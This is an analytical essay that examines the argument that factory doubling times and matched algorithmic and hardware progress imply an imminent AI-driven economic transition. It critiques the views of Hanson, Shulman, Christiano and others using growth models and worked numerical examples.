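# Factory doubling times, algorithmic progress and the case for an imminent economic transition

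## What is the argument, and who has made it?

The world economy takes fifteen to twenty years to double in size, while a factory, by some estimates, can produce goods worth as much as its own equipment within months. A number of economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that if machines can make machines that quickly, something else must be limiting growth, and they usually point to the supply of human workers. In their view, AI that could do the workers' jobs would let the whole economy grow at closer to the pace of its factories. A separate observation, that computer programs have improved about as fast as computer chips, can make such AI seem only a few years off.

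How fast an automated economy could grow is a separate question from how soon there will be one, though people often confuse the two. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks an automated economy might double every month and could arrive at any time in roughly the next century.

### Growth rates, capital and computation

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate, which equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the rate. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, puts the historical average growth of world output at 3.5% a year, which gives a doubling time of about 20 years (0.69 / 0.035). Hanson's figure of fifteen years corresponds to growth of about 4.6%. At 30% a year, the doubling time falls to 2.3 years. An economy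 that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) sets the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30% a year and asks whether the world will cross it by 2100. An economic transition means a lasting rise in growth to about that rate or more, roughly ten times today's rate. "Imminent" means within about ten years, a much shorter horizon than Davidson's.

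Capital is the produced equipment, buildings and infrastructure that people use to make other things. It does not include workers or ore in the ground. Full automation means production in which machines do all the work, including building, supplying and repairing the machines. A car plant with robots on the line and human crews to maintain them is far from fully automated.

An algorithm is a procedure by which a computer solves a problem, and algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. The two gains multiply. If, over two years, a dollar comes to buy twice as much computation and the best algorithm comes to need half as much, the same dollar pays for four times as much work. When the two rates are equal, the combined gain doubles in half the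 time that either would take alone, so a match between them matters for forecasting when AI will reach a given level of ability.

### The steps

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Factories can double their capital in months.
2. The economy as a whole doubles far more slowly because human labour is scarce, and extra machines are worth little without people to run them.
3. AI can replace that labour, so an economy with such AI could grow about as fast as its factories can copy themselves.
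4. Algorithms and hardware improve together at a fast rate, so AI of this kind will come soon.
5. Therefore the transition is near.

Steps 1 to 3 concern speed. Everything about the date rests on step 4.

People who make the argument tend to leave several assumptions unstated. A factory buys its steel, chips and electricity from outside, so the move from step 1 to step 3 assumes that mines, power stations and suppliers can all expand as fast as the factory. Step 3 also assumes that AI will come with robots able to do physical work, and that the owners of an automated economy will reinvest most of its output in more machines.

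Step 4 omits the most. Two technologies can improve at the same slow rate, so showing that their rates match doesn't establish how fast either is improving. Even if AI is improving quickly, we can't predict when it will be able to do nearly all human jobs without knowing how much more it must improve. Step 5 also omits the time firms would need to build and install the machines once the AI exists.

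### Hanson's two premises

The factory figure comes from *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. He writes, without showing a calculation, that factories usually double capital on a scale "ranging from a few weeks to a few months". Human workers multiply much more slowly than machines, and since capital is of little use without workers, growth today has to come mainly from innovation. If factories could make substitutes for almost all human workers, Hanson thinks the economy could plausibly double every month or so. He relies on an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital alone. In *Next Big Thing*, a page of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he makes the same point but adds, as the post does not, that the models allowing a doubling in a month or a week are simple ones "which assume no other changes".

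Hanson bases his dates on earlier jumps in the growth rate, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, rather than on computers. He extrapolates that the next jump should come "sometime in roughly the next century", and expects the economy to be doubling every month within about five years of the jump beginning. If it is plausible that machines as capable as humans will appear in the next century or so, he thinks labour made in factories is the likely cause. He dismisses the rival idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. He regards it as one of thousands of imaginable feedback loops, and thinks very few such loops have ever changed the world's growth rate.

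The second premise is older. Hanson set it out around 2013 in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, also on Overcoming Bias. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, so the amount of computing a dollar bought had doubled about every two years. He wrote that algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate "well within a factor of two" of that.

The factor of two applies to the rates of improvement, not the total gains. He quotes an account of a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster after fifteen years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The gain from algorithms was therefore about 43 times as large, but the doubling times were about eighteen months for hardware and twelve for algorithms.

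Hanson treats this match as a puzzle to explain and does not use it to forecast anything about the wider economy. The explanation he finds most promising is that better hardware lets people try out more algorithms. If that is right, he says, algorithm gains will slow when hardware gains do, and there is "less prospect for self-improving algorithms making huge gains". This is a problem for anyone who uses the match as a premise for step 4, because his explanation gives a reason to doubt that software will improve rapidly without similar gains in hardware.

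### *The Age of Em* and its critic

The most likely place for Hanson to have joined the two premises, if he did so at all, is *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy of brain emulations. An emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. His essay *Brain emulation economies* (2015), in Angle Journal, shares text with the book and summarises the growth argument. Hanson argues that factories could make ems as fast as they could make machines for the ems to operate, so labour would grow as fast as capital, and the economy might double in a month, a week or less. He again bases the timing on the pattern of past eras, which points to some time in the next century. The essay does not discuss algorithms keeping pace with hardware.

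That match is also missing from the passages on growth that Hanson and Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, argued over when the book came out. On a page that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson expects faster growth because of stiffer competition, less product variety, denser cities and the ease of copying a whole productive team. The combined argument is therefore a reconstruction that takes one premise from each of two blog posts. Hanson does not draw the combined conclusion in either post.

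Caplan also treats speed and arrival as separate questions. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that the world economy "will never double in size annually, much less monthly", whatever happens with AI, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have said the same before farming or industry took off. He agreed that obstacles delayed those eras and that regulation would delay this one, but said his book was mainly about what happens after people have overcome them. This comes close to admitting that the book does not settle the date.

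In a rejoinder on his blog Bet On It, Caplan wrote that he could believe in a 1% chance that ems would emerge within a century. Given ems, he thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling. He also complained that Hanson was "mechanically applying standard growth theory" to a situation for which nobody had designed it. Caplan supports his figures with little more than a general distrust of dramatic predictions, so they reflect the strength of his disbelief more than any evidence about growth. His complaint about the model is more serious, and it holds whether or not one shares his odds.

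### Christiano and Shulman

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), made a related case in 2014. He expected human-level AI to raise growth rates by at least a factor of ten. He argued that AI could speed up technological progress. Even without better technology, if capital replaced human labour, growth would no longer be limited by the pace of human reproduction, and society could expand as fast as robots could build more robots, until resources ran short. On timing, he said only that human-level AI had more than a one-in-five chance of arriving within his lifetime. He expected the change to build up gradually.

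Christiano was more specific in *Hyperbolic growth*, whose title refers to growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. He lists successive doublings of the world economy that take twenty years (ending in 2025), ten years (ending in 2035), five years (ending in 2040) and two years (ending in 2042). On that schedule, growth passes 30% a year around 2040. Even this early date is about fourteen years away as of 2026, outside the ten-year limit for "imminent".

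Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy on AI, comes closest to using both premises in one account. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he cited estimates from the research group Epoch that hardware efficiency was doubling in about two years and algorithmic efficiency in less than one. Budgets for training large AI models were doubling in about six months, so spending contributed the most.

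On those figures, algorithms were improving at least twice as fast as hardware. Shulman's case depends on feedback, in which AI speeds up its own development, and does not need the two rates to match. People now do most of the work of designing chips and programs. Shulman suggested that once AI does a large share of it, the doubling time for software progress might drop from about eight months to four, and then keep falling. Hanson's hardware post gives reasons to doubt this kind of self-improvement. Someone who takes the matching rates from Hanson and the early arrival from Shulman is therefore combining two writers who disagree about the mechanism that is supposed to make AI arrive early.

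Factories come later in Shulman's story. He imagines AI directing human workers through headsets while they convert the car industry to making robots. Each year that industry produces enough machinery, by mass, for about a billion human-sized robots. From then on, robots would do more and more of the building. He thinks the robots and the industry that makes them would double in a little less than a year at first, and eventually in months. He bases these figures on estimates of what robots would cost to build and how much work they could do. His version of the factory premise is therefore better supported than Hanson's half-sentence, although most of the inputs are his own rough guesses.

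Shulman returned to the subject in 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) He said AI would raise growth by making thinking cheap and abundant, which would speed up innovation, and by automating work, which would remove "the human bottleneck on the expansion of physical industry". Rob Wiblin, the host, summarised Shulman's view as being that the world economy could double in well under a year, compared with every fifteen years now. They discuss growth on the assumption that AI already does almost all the work, so the short doubling times describe what would follow AGI and do not help predict when it will arrive.

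More technical studies also take that conditional form. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which cites Shulman, assumes that human labour has been automated and examines how quickly physical capital could then reproduce itself, using government data on what each industry buys from the others. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), reviewed the arguments on both sides and found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, though they thought high confidence unwarranted. They left open, among other questions, how quickly AI automation could occur, which step 4 requires an answer to.

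## How quickly does a factory produce its own worth?

Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias gives no calculation, data or example of a factory to support his range of a few weeks to a few months. He also doesn't say what he is measuring, and people use a factory's "doubling time" to mean at least five different things:

- **Sales against equipment:** how long a plant takes to sell goods worth as much as its machines.
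- **Value added against equipment:** the same, after subtracting the parts, materials and energy that the plant buys.
- **Payback time:** how long one machine takes to earn or save its purchase price.
- **Construction time:** how long it takes to build a new plant.
- **Replication time:** how long a set of factories takes to make a working copy of everything it uses, including its suppliers' machines, the power stations and the mines.

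The growth argument depends on the replication time, because an economy doubles its capacity only when it has twice as much of everything it runs on. Shulman meant this quantity when he asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce the same amount again. The other four measures are tempting substitutes because they are easier to work out.

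### Sales and value added

A plant's sales include the value of everything it buys, so they overstate what the plant itself produces. In 1999, American machinery makers' output was worth $256.5 billion, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinery* series. That total already excludes sales from one machinery maker to another, under the definition in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output for Manufacturing*. Their value added was $111.1 billion, or 43% of output, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series for the industry. Steel mills, parts makers, power companies and other suppliers produced the other 57%.

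Whatever their equipment was worth, the machinery makers therefore needed 2.3 times as long to add that much value as to sell that much output. If selling that much took three months, adding that much value would take about seven. The figures are old, but the same kind of gap exists in any industry that buys parts from other firms. Shulman puts the car industry's revenue at over $2 trillion a year for more than 60 million cars, or roughly $33,000 a car. That sum includes the steel, glass, tyres and electronics that carmakers buy.

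In chipmaking, a factory takes more than a year to produce its own worth, even when output is measured by sales. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that TSMC, the leading company that makes chips to other firms' designs, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. At that rate, TSMC takes about 17 months to sell chips worth as much as its plant and equipment, before subtracting the costs of materials, power and staff. TSMC also doesn't make the equipment it would need for another factory. It buys the lithography machines that print the circuits, and the most advanced come only from ASML, a Dutch company that relies on many specialised suppliers for the thousands of parts in each machine.

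Anyone defending a range of weeks to months would need to divide output by equipment for several industries. The US government collects the data for this, but Hanson doesn't cite any of it. One table listed in *All Fixed Asset Tables* gives the value of equipment and software by industry.

US private equipment was worth $9.28 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*. Gross domestic product, the value added by the entire economy, was about $29 trillion that year. The country therefore produces the worth of its private equipment in under four months, which is within Hanson's range. But the value of that equipment grew by only 3.6% in 2024, before adjusting for inflation, and at that rate it would take about 19 years to double.

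The two figures are compatible because most of GDP is things like health care, housing and food, which can't serve as factory equipment, and because much of the new equipment only replaces what has worn out. Machinery makers' value added, adjusted for prices, was also 1.4% lower in 2024 than in 2017, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Chain-Type Quantity Index for Real GDP*.

None of this refutes Hanson, who thinks a shortage of workers holds investment back. But an economy can have a high ratio of output to equipment and still add equipment slowly, so we can't infer from the ratio alone how fast the stock of equipment would grow if workers were no longer scarce.

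### An invented plant

The answer depends a lot on what one counts. Suppose a plant has equipment worth 100 and sells goods worth 200 a year. In six months, it sells goods worth as much as its equipment.

If the plant could turn its sales into more working equipment continuously, with no delay, the new machines would start producing before the six months were up, and growth would compound. The growth rate would be 200/100, or 2 per year, and the doubling time would be 0.69/2 = 0.35 years, or 4.2 months.

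But the plant's suppliers own another 150 of capital, in a steelworks, a parts factory and a share of a power station, and that has to double too if production is to double. Total capital is now 250, while the output available for investment is still 200, because the suppliers' output goes into the plant's goods. Growth falls to 200/250 = 0.80 a year. If 8% of the capital wears out each year and has to be replaced, growth is 0.80 - 0.08 = 0.72 a year, and the doubling time is 11.6 months. That is nearly three times the 4.2 months for the plant alone, ignoring wear.

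Comparing a plant's total sales with only its own machines counts what its suppliers produced but leaves out their capital. One can correct this by including the suppliers' capital or by subtracting their output, which leaves the plant's value added. If the invented plant bought inputs worth 57% of its sales, as the machinery makers did in 1999, it would add 86 of value a year and take 14 months to match the value of its equipment.

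Even 11.6 months is optimistic, because it assumes that the suppliers buy nothing from anyone else, that labour costs nothing, and that the owners reinvest all of the output. If they reinvested half, growth would be 0.40 - 0.08 = 0.32 a year and the doubling time 2.2 years. The example also assumes that output can become whatever equipment the chain needs. To get a steelworks, a plant that makes washing machines has to sell them and buy the steelworks from someone else, which works only if someone else has the capacity to build one.

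### The six-week robot

The shortest times in this debate usually come from payback calculations. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. The robot would cover its price after 1,000 hours, or just under six weeks. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it would save $262,800, nearly nine times its price.

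Other versions of the calculation differ mainly in their inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start with a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a job paying $50,000 a year. They assume it can work about five times as many hours as an employee, which makes its work worth $250,000 a year, and they subtract $25,000 for electricity, maintenance and other costs. The robot then pays for itself in a little over five months. Shulman does the same calculation for an AI chip that costs $30,000 and does work for which a skilled person earns $100 an hour. The chip pays for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

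These calculations are sensible for someone deciding whether to buy a robot, but they don't measure how quickly robots can make robots, because the payback time depends on the wage of the labour replaced. If Binder's robot replaced labour at $3 an hour, it would take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, to pay for itself. At $100 an hour it would take 12 and a half days, even though the robot and the factory that built it would be the same.

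Labour costs $30 an hour while workers are scarce, but if robots could do the same work in large numbers, competition would push that price down towards the cost of running a robot. Payback times would then get longer, even if factories were producing robots faster than before.

The error can also go in the other direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that robots could multiply faster than their own earnings allow, because such a high return would attract outside investment. Growth would then depend on how fast factories could build the robots, which also limits how many robots the money saved on wages can buy.

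On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel remarked that Shulman was describing a financial return. Shulman agreed and said that the physical return would diverge from it. He tries to estimate the physical return from the financial one, starting with how companies account for the cost of their factories. A firm might use a factory for ten years and assign about a tenth of its cost to each year's products. If the whole industrial system is to double in one year, it has to build a new factory for this year's production and can't spread the cost over a decade. Shulman reckons that this raises the capital cost of each robot about tenfold.

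He expects larger production runs, better designs and the removal of human labour to offset this by cutting costs by a factor of ten or more. A robot that costs $50,000 today might cost $5,000 on current accounting, then about $50,000 again once the factories have to pay for themselves in a year. He values the robot's work at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so he estimates that the first doubling would take less than a year.

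The adjustment for factories improves on simple payback, but the result depends heavily on a guess. If costs fell by a factor of three instead of ten, the final cost would more than triple. He also still values the robot's work by comparison with a human worker's. A full replication estimate would count the robot-hours, machine-hours and tonnes of material that go into a robot and its share of the factory, without using wages.

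Binder uses government accounts of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy would double in about a year. That is nearly nine times the six weeks his robot takes to pay for itself, which he doesn't use as his growth estimate either.

Energy payback time is a more physical measure that doesn't depend on wages. It is how long a solar panel must run to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that this takes under a year for the best panels, and about two-thirds of a year in sunny deserts near the equator. But the usual method divides the energy used to build the panel factory among all the panels it will ever make. An industry trying to double each year would have to supply that energy up front, so it would take longer to recover it.

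Shulman thinks a further tenfold improvement could bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month. He notes that the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1. That fall in price is only indirect evidence of how much energy it will take to build panel factories in future. Energy is also only one of many inputs, and a panel that generates the energy used to make it within eight months has not produced the silicon, glass and machinery for the next panel.

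### Time to build a plant

New power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, not counting permit delays, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Their fastest example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took ten months. These are the only real construction times in the estimates discussed here, and even the shortest is longer than Hanson's "few months".

Doubling time can be shorter or longer than construction time. A rich enough company with one plant could build ten more at once and have eleven when they open. But if an industry must save several years of output to pay for one new plant, its doubling time will be longer than the construction time. Construction adds a delay, because a half-built factory uses steel and labour but produces nothing.

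We can put a delay into the invented example. Suppose all new capital takes a year to start working. The investment that comes into use today is then based on last year's output, which was smaller. If *g* is the growth rate, last year's output was smaller by a factor of e^(-*g*), so growth has to satisfy

*g* = 0.80 × e^(-*g*) - 0.08

The solution is about 0.44 a year, which gives a doubling time of 19 months, up from 11.6. The faster an economy grows, the more a given delay slows it, because last year's output is a smaller fraction of this year's.

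MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simpler illustration. Suppose that automated factories can make an equal number of new factories in two years, and that three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods. The stock then grows 1.75 times every two years, doubling in about two and a half years. This is about 32% growth a year, just above the 30% that marks an economic transition. So fast growth under full automation wouldn't require factories that double in weeks, because even this fairly slow replication time would be enough if the whole economy could achieve it.

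They expect that robots working day and night would build faster than people do now, which seems reasonable. But Tesla was building only one factory, and it could buy machine tools, cement and cranes from suppliers who were not trying to double their own capacity at the same time. When every industry expands at once, they all compete for the same machines, so the ten months in Shanghai may be a poor guide to how long construction would take.

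### Duckweed, flies and bacteria

Writers who expect very fast growth often point to living things, which copy everything they need. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week in ideal conditions. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can do so in under 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* reportedly doubles in less than ten minutes. Shulman adds that cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours.

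Unlike payback times, these are replication times. A fruit fly has a body, a digestive system, limbs and a small brain, and it produces more of all of them. This rules out the objection that the laws of physics prevent anything complicated from copying itself in days.

It doesn't rule out much else. All of the figures are for ideal conditions, which never last. A gram of duckweed that kept doubling every two days would weigh more than the Earth after about six months. Shulman also points out that something has to provide the ideal conditions. The fastest bacteria live on food that something else has made, and organisms that get their own energy from the sun take longer to double. A factory that buys all its parts similarly depends on what others have made.

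Wiblin raised another difficulty on 80,000 Hours, which is that larger and more complex organisms tend to double more slowly. He guessed that mouse populations double in a couple of months, and that human populations grow by only about 4% a year at their fastest. An economy that makes computer chips is complicated, so perhaps it would also double slowly.

Shulman accepted that the trend is real but thought much of it comes from the difficulty of finding food. With unlimited feed, farm chickens reach an enormous size in six weeks, which no wild bird could do. Humans are slow partly because each child has to learn everything afresh, whereas a company can copy a trained AI onto a new computer at once. The point about learning is a good one, since copying removes a delay that any human workforce faces. The chicken example is less convincing because it only shows how fast one animal can grow when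 farms and feed mills supply it. A replication estimate also has to include the time needed to expand the farms and feed mills.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that industry might even grow faster than populations in nature. Predators and disease hold back wild populations but would not affect factories. Unlike an engineer, evolution can't plan ahead, so it can't accept a loss now to build something that speeds up growth later. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not confident that the economy would grow as fast as flies do, and they mention planning approval and property rights among the obstacles.

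The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build industrial goods the way an organism builds itself. Each tiny duckweed plant contains all the machinery for making more duckweed, and needs little more than light, water, air and some dissolved minerals. Industry splits the same job among mines, smelters, chemical works and chip plants, each with large, specialised equipment. Biological growth also makes a different kind of product. Shulman points out that brains grow with random connections, so no two are alike and nobody can load a file into one, while a chip's precise layout lets it run an existing AI straight away. He thinks technology might one day combine the two, but prefers not to rely on it. His estimate that the number of robots could double in months assumes metal machines made in ordinary factories.

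## Why would manufactured workers speed up growth?

Suppose a country's factories and all their suppliers duplicated their equipment in a year. The number of workers would stay about the same, so output would fall well short of doubling, and each extra machine would add less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns.

### More machines for the same workers

The usual way to write this down is a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output *Y* depends on capital *K*, labour *L* and the level of technology *B*:

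*Y* = *B* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, puts capital's share today at 33%. If the number of machines doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so output per machine falls to 63% of what it was before.

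If people reinvest a share *s* of output *Y*, and a fraction *d* of capital *K* wears out each year, capital grows at a yearly rate of *s* × *Y*/*K* - *d*. In the invented plant and its suppliers, 100 of capital produces 80 a year and 8% wears out. If people reinvest a fifth of output, capital at first grows at 0.20 × 0.80 - 0.08 = 8% a year. By the time capital has doubled, each 100 of it produces only 50, and its growth has fallen to 2%. Growth stops when each 100 of capital produces 40, because all the investment then goes on replacing worn-out machines. The economy then has 2.8 times as much capital as it started with, but only 1.4 times the output.

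Reinvesting more only delays this. If people reinvested everything and consumed nothing, output would still stop at 3.2 times its starting level.

Growth that lasts has to come from more people or better technology. In the long run, capital and output grow at the same rate, and the function above then gives

output growth = population growth + 1.5 × technology growth

With population growing at 1% a year and technology improving at 1.5%, the economy grows at 3.25%, close to the historical average for the world. The share of output reinvested and the speed at which factories make machines affect how rich a country becomes, but not its long-run growth rate.

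Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that machines substitute for workers no more easily than the Cobb-Douglas function assumes. If they substitute less easily, extra machines add even less to output than the function implies.

### When machines do the work

Now suppose that machines can do every job, so the workforce grows along with the machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the production function becomes the AK model:

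*Y* = *AK*

Here *A* is the yearly output of one unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Capital again grows by *sY* - *dK*. Replacing *Y* with *AK* and dividing by *K* gives the growth rate:

*g* = *sA* - *d*

Nothing in this formula shrinks as capital accumulates, so growth doesn't fade. With *A* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.08, as in the invented plant, the results are:

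| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% a year | 11.6 months |
| 50% | 32% a year | 26 months |
| 40% | 24% a year | 2.9 years |
| 20% | 8% a year | 8.7 years |
| 10% | 0 | never |

Because *s* and *A* multiply each other, halving the share of output reinvested slows growth exactly as much as halving the output of every machine. This economy has to reinvest 47.5% of its output to grow at 30% a year, the threshold for an economic transition. An economy that automated everything and kept reinvesting a fifth of its output would grow faster than almost any country does now, but much more slowly than 30% a year.

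It is uncertain whether people would save more. They would have a good reason to, because in this example raising the reinvested share from 20% to 50% cuts consumption at first but leaves it higher after about two years. Trammell and Korinek note that a higher return on capital can raise or lower saving. People who live on income from capital currently save more than wage earners do, so automation might raise saving by shifting income towards them. But if retired people own most of the capital, they may prefer to spend it.

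Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reach 30% growth with a saving rate of only 20%, which they say is in line with past saving rates in Western countries. They assume that technology stops improving once AI exists and that enough computing to replace one worker costs about $15,000. In AK terms, their economy has an *A* of about 1.5, nearly twice the invented plant's, because cheap computing replaces expensive labour.

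Their result depends heavily on the $15,000 figure, which comes from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does and leaves out the cost of robots. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, their formula would require the economy to save all its income. Adding a $100,000 robot for each worker would raise the required saving rate to about 83%. But a robot that worked around the clock could replace several people, and mass production should make robots cheaper. They also leave out wear, but say that if 30% of the machines wore out each year, the economy would have to save about 40%, as some East Asian countries have done.

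Land and natural resources don't multiply with the machines, so they bring back some diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to land and natural resources below 5%. With a share of 5%, doubling all the machines multiplies output by 1.93, and long-run growth is 20 times the rate at which technology improves. If technology improved by 1% a year, output would then grow by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in today's economy if the population stayed constant.

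A machine that could do any job would be worth building even at a high price. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, investors choose between equipping human workers and building machines to replace them. If capital earns a third of income, replacing workers becomes profitable once capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a replacement machine. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. On those figures, the machine would be worth building if it cost less than about $850,000. The obstacle to automation is that nobody knows how to build such a machine.

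### Hanson's 2001 model

Hanson's 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, takes a standard growth model and adds machines that can do human jobs. In the model, ordinary computers make human workers more productive, while intelligent machines add to the number of workers. Nobody builds intelligent machines until computers become cheap enough, and then investors build as many as the economy can profitably use.

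Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, the human population grows by 1.5% a year and other technology improves by 1% a year. In his model, capital never wears out, new machines start work immediately, and the interest rate stays constant. The exponents on the inputs are 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for ordinary computers and 0.50 for all other capital. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input multiplies output by only 1.7. He chose these strong diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative.

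Prices that halve every two years fall at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year. Before intelligent machines, the model gives growth of

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 - 0.50 - 0.02) = 4.3%

When the machines take over, labour's exponent moves from people to computers, and growth becomes

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 - 0.50 - 0.27) = 45%

The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If people kept some jobs, so that human labour's exponent fell to 0.05 instead of zero, the doubling time would be 27 months.

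The formula also shows that the entire speed-up in this model depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If computer prices stopped falling when the machines took over, growth would be 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before. If prices halved every four years, it would be about 25%. An AK economy, by contrast, can grow quickly without any technological progress, because doubling its machines always doubles its output.

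Hanson's results are also sensitive to how strong the diminishing returns are. When he raises all the exponents by 20%, and lowers general technological progress to keep today's growth about the same, the doubling time after the transition falls below six months. In another version, which he sets aside as less conservative, technology improves with experience of production. Shifting just 0.009 of labour's exponent from people to machines then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and if another 0.001 is shifted, growth never settles at a steady rate. Because such small changes have such large effects, it is hard to put much trust in exact doubling times.

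He also considers machines taking over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. In his example, people's relative advantage is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. If output per person also grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years.

The paper mentions a date from Hanson's extrapolation of past jumps in growth, which gave 2025 as the median date for the economy to shift to a doubling time of one to two years. The economy made no such shift by then. Hanson had warned that the projection was very uncertain, and a missed median is only weak evidence against it. The missed date is no evidence against the growth model, which takes the arrival of cheap machine intelligence as given.

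### When machines also do research

The argument so far assumes that the pace of technological progress doesn't depend on the size of the economy. If AI also did the research, a larger economy could run more AI researchers, and their discoveries would make the economy even larger.

Erdil and Besiroglu work out when this loop would make growth keep accelerating. They write output as technology multiplied by *K*^*b*, where *K* is capital and *b* measures how much output rises when capital does. Research gets harder as technology advances, so doubling research effort less than doubles technology. They use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that doubling the effort eventually multiplies technology by about 2^0.32, or 1.25.

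In a fully automated economy with no scarce resources, *b* is 1. Doubling the machines doubles output directly. It also allows twice as much research, which eventually raises output by another 25%, so output ends up 2.5 times as high. The economy can then reinvest more per machine, so the next doubling takes less time. Economists call this increasing returns, and it produces the hyperbolic growth that Christiano wrote about.

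More generally, growth accelerates if *b* + 0.32 is greater than 1, so *b* has to be above 0.68. Full automation easily meets this condition, even if 5% of income goes to land and resources. By this measure, automating research alone wouldn't be enough, because if people still did most of the production, *b* would be about a third and the sum would be 0.65.

Trammell and Korinek come to a similar conclusion. In one of their models, which uses the same kind of estimate, automating research alone raises the long-run pace of technological progress from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. A burst of progress could still come first. They calculate that if the software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now. Such a burst might speed up the automation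 of production, which would raise growth permanently.

The 0.32 figure is for research by people across the whole American economy, and the figure for AI research might be higher. The figure for computer chips is about 5, assuming chipmakers gained nothing from research in other industries, and for software it is above 1. At those values, research on chips or software could keep accelerating without automated factories.

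But automated research might also do worse. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, so more researchers can't always speed them up. AI might need data that only a growing economy can generate. Firms might invest less in inventions if rivals replaced those inventions too quickly for anyone to profit. Trammell and Korinek show that any of these limits could prevent automated research from causing explosive growth by itself. If production were automated too, growth would still speed up.

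### Who would buy the output?

If machines do all the work, people earn nothing from working, and it isn't obvious who would buy what the machines make. Most growth models don't deal with this, because they assume that whatever people don't consume gets invested. In *Artificial intelligence, jobs, inequality and productivity*, Gries and Naudé (2018) observe that such models, including most recent work on AI, concentrate on supply. They add limits on demand to a standard growth model. Their later model, in *Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth*, drops the usual assumption that a single typical household can stand for everyone, so that low spending can hold growth back.

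In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the problem by imagining an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. After full automation, the workers have no income and the owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each. Total demand is 200 units, although the machines could produce 10,000. The owners have no reason to build more machines, and output falls.

One reply is that the output of a fast-growing economy would consist largely of machines, which other firms would buy. In the AK example with half of output reinvested, that half goes into new capacity. Governments could also buy a great deal, such as weapons, power stations or spacecraft. Rivalry would push firms and governments to keep investing. If two countries started at the same size, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have 2.2 times the capacity of the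 second after two years. A country that feared its neighbour might therefore keep building even after its citizens had enough to consume.

Past investment booms give some reason for doubt. In *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, Mao points out that investment and government spending drove rapid growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and China but couldn't sustain it indefinitely. He still thinks an economy could in principle grow without human consumers. Those booms also took place in economies that needed human workers, so diminishing returns would have slowed growth anyway.

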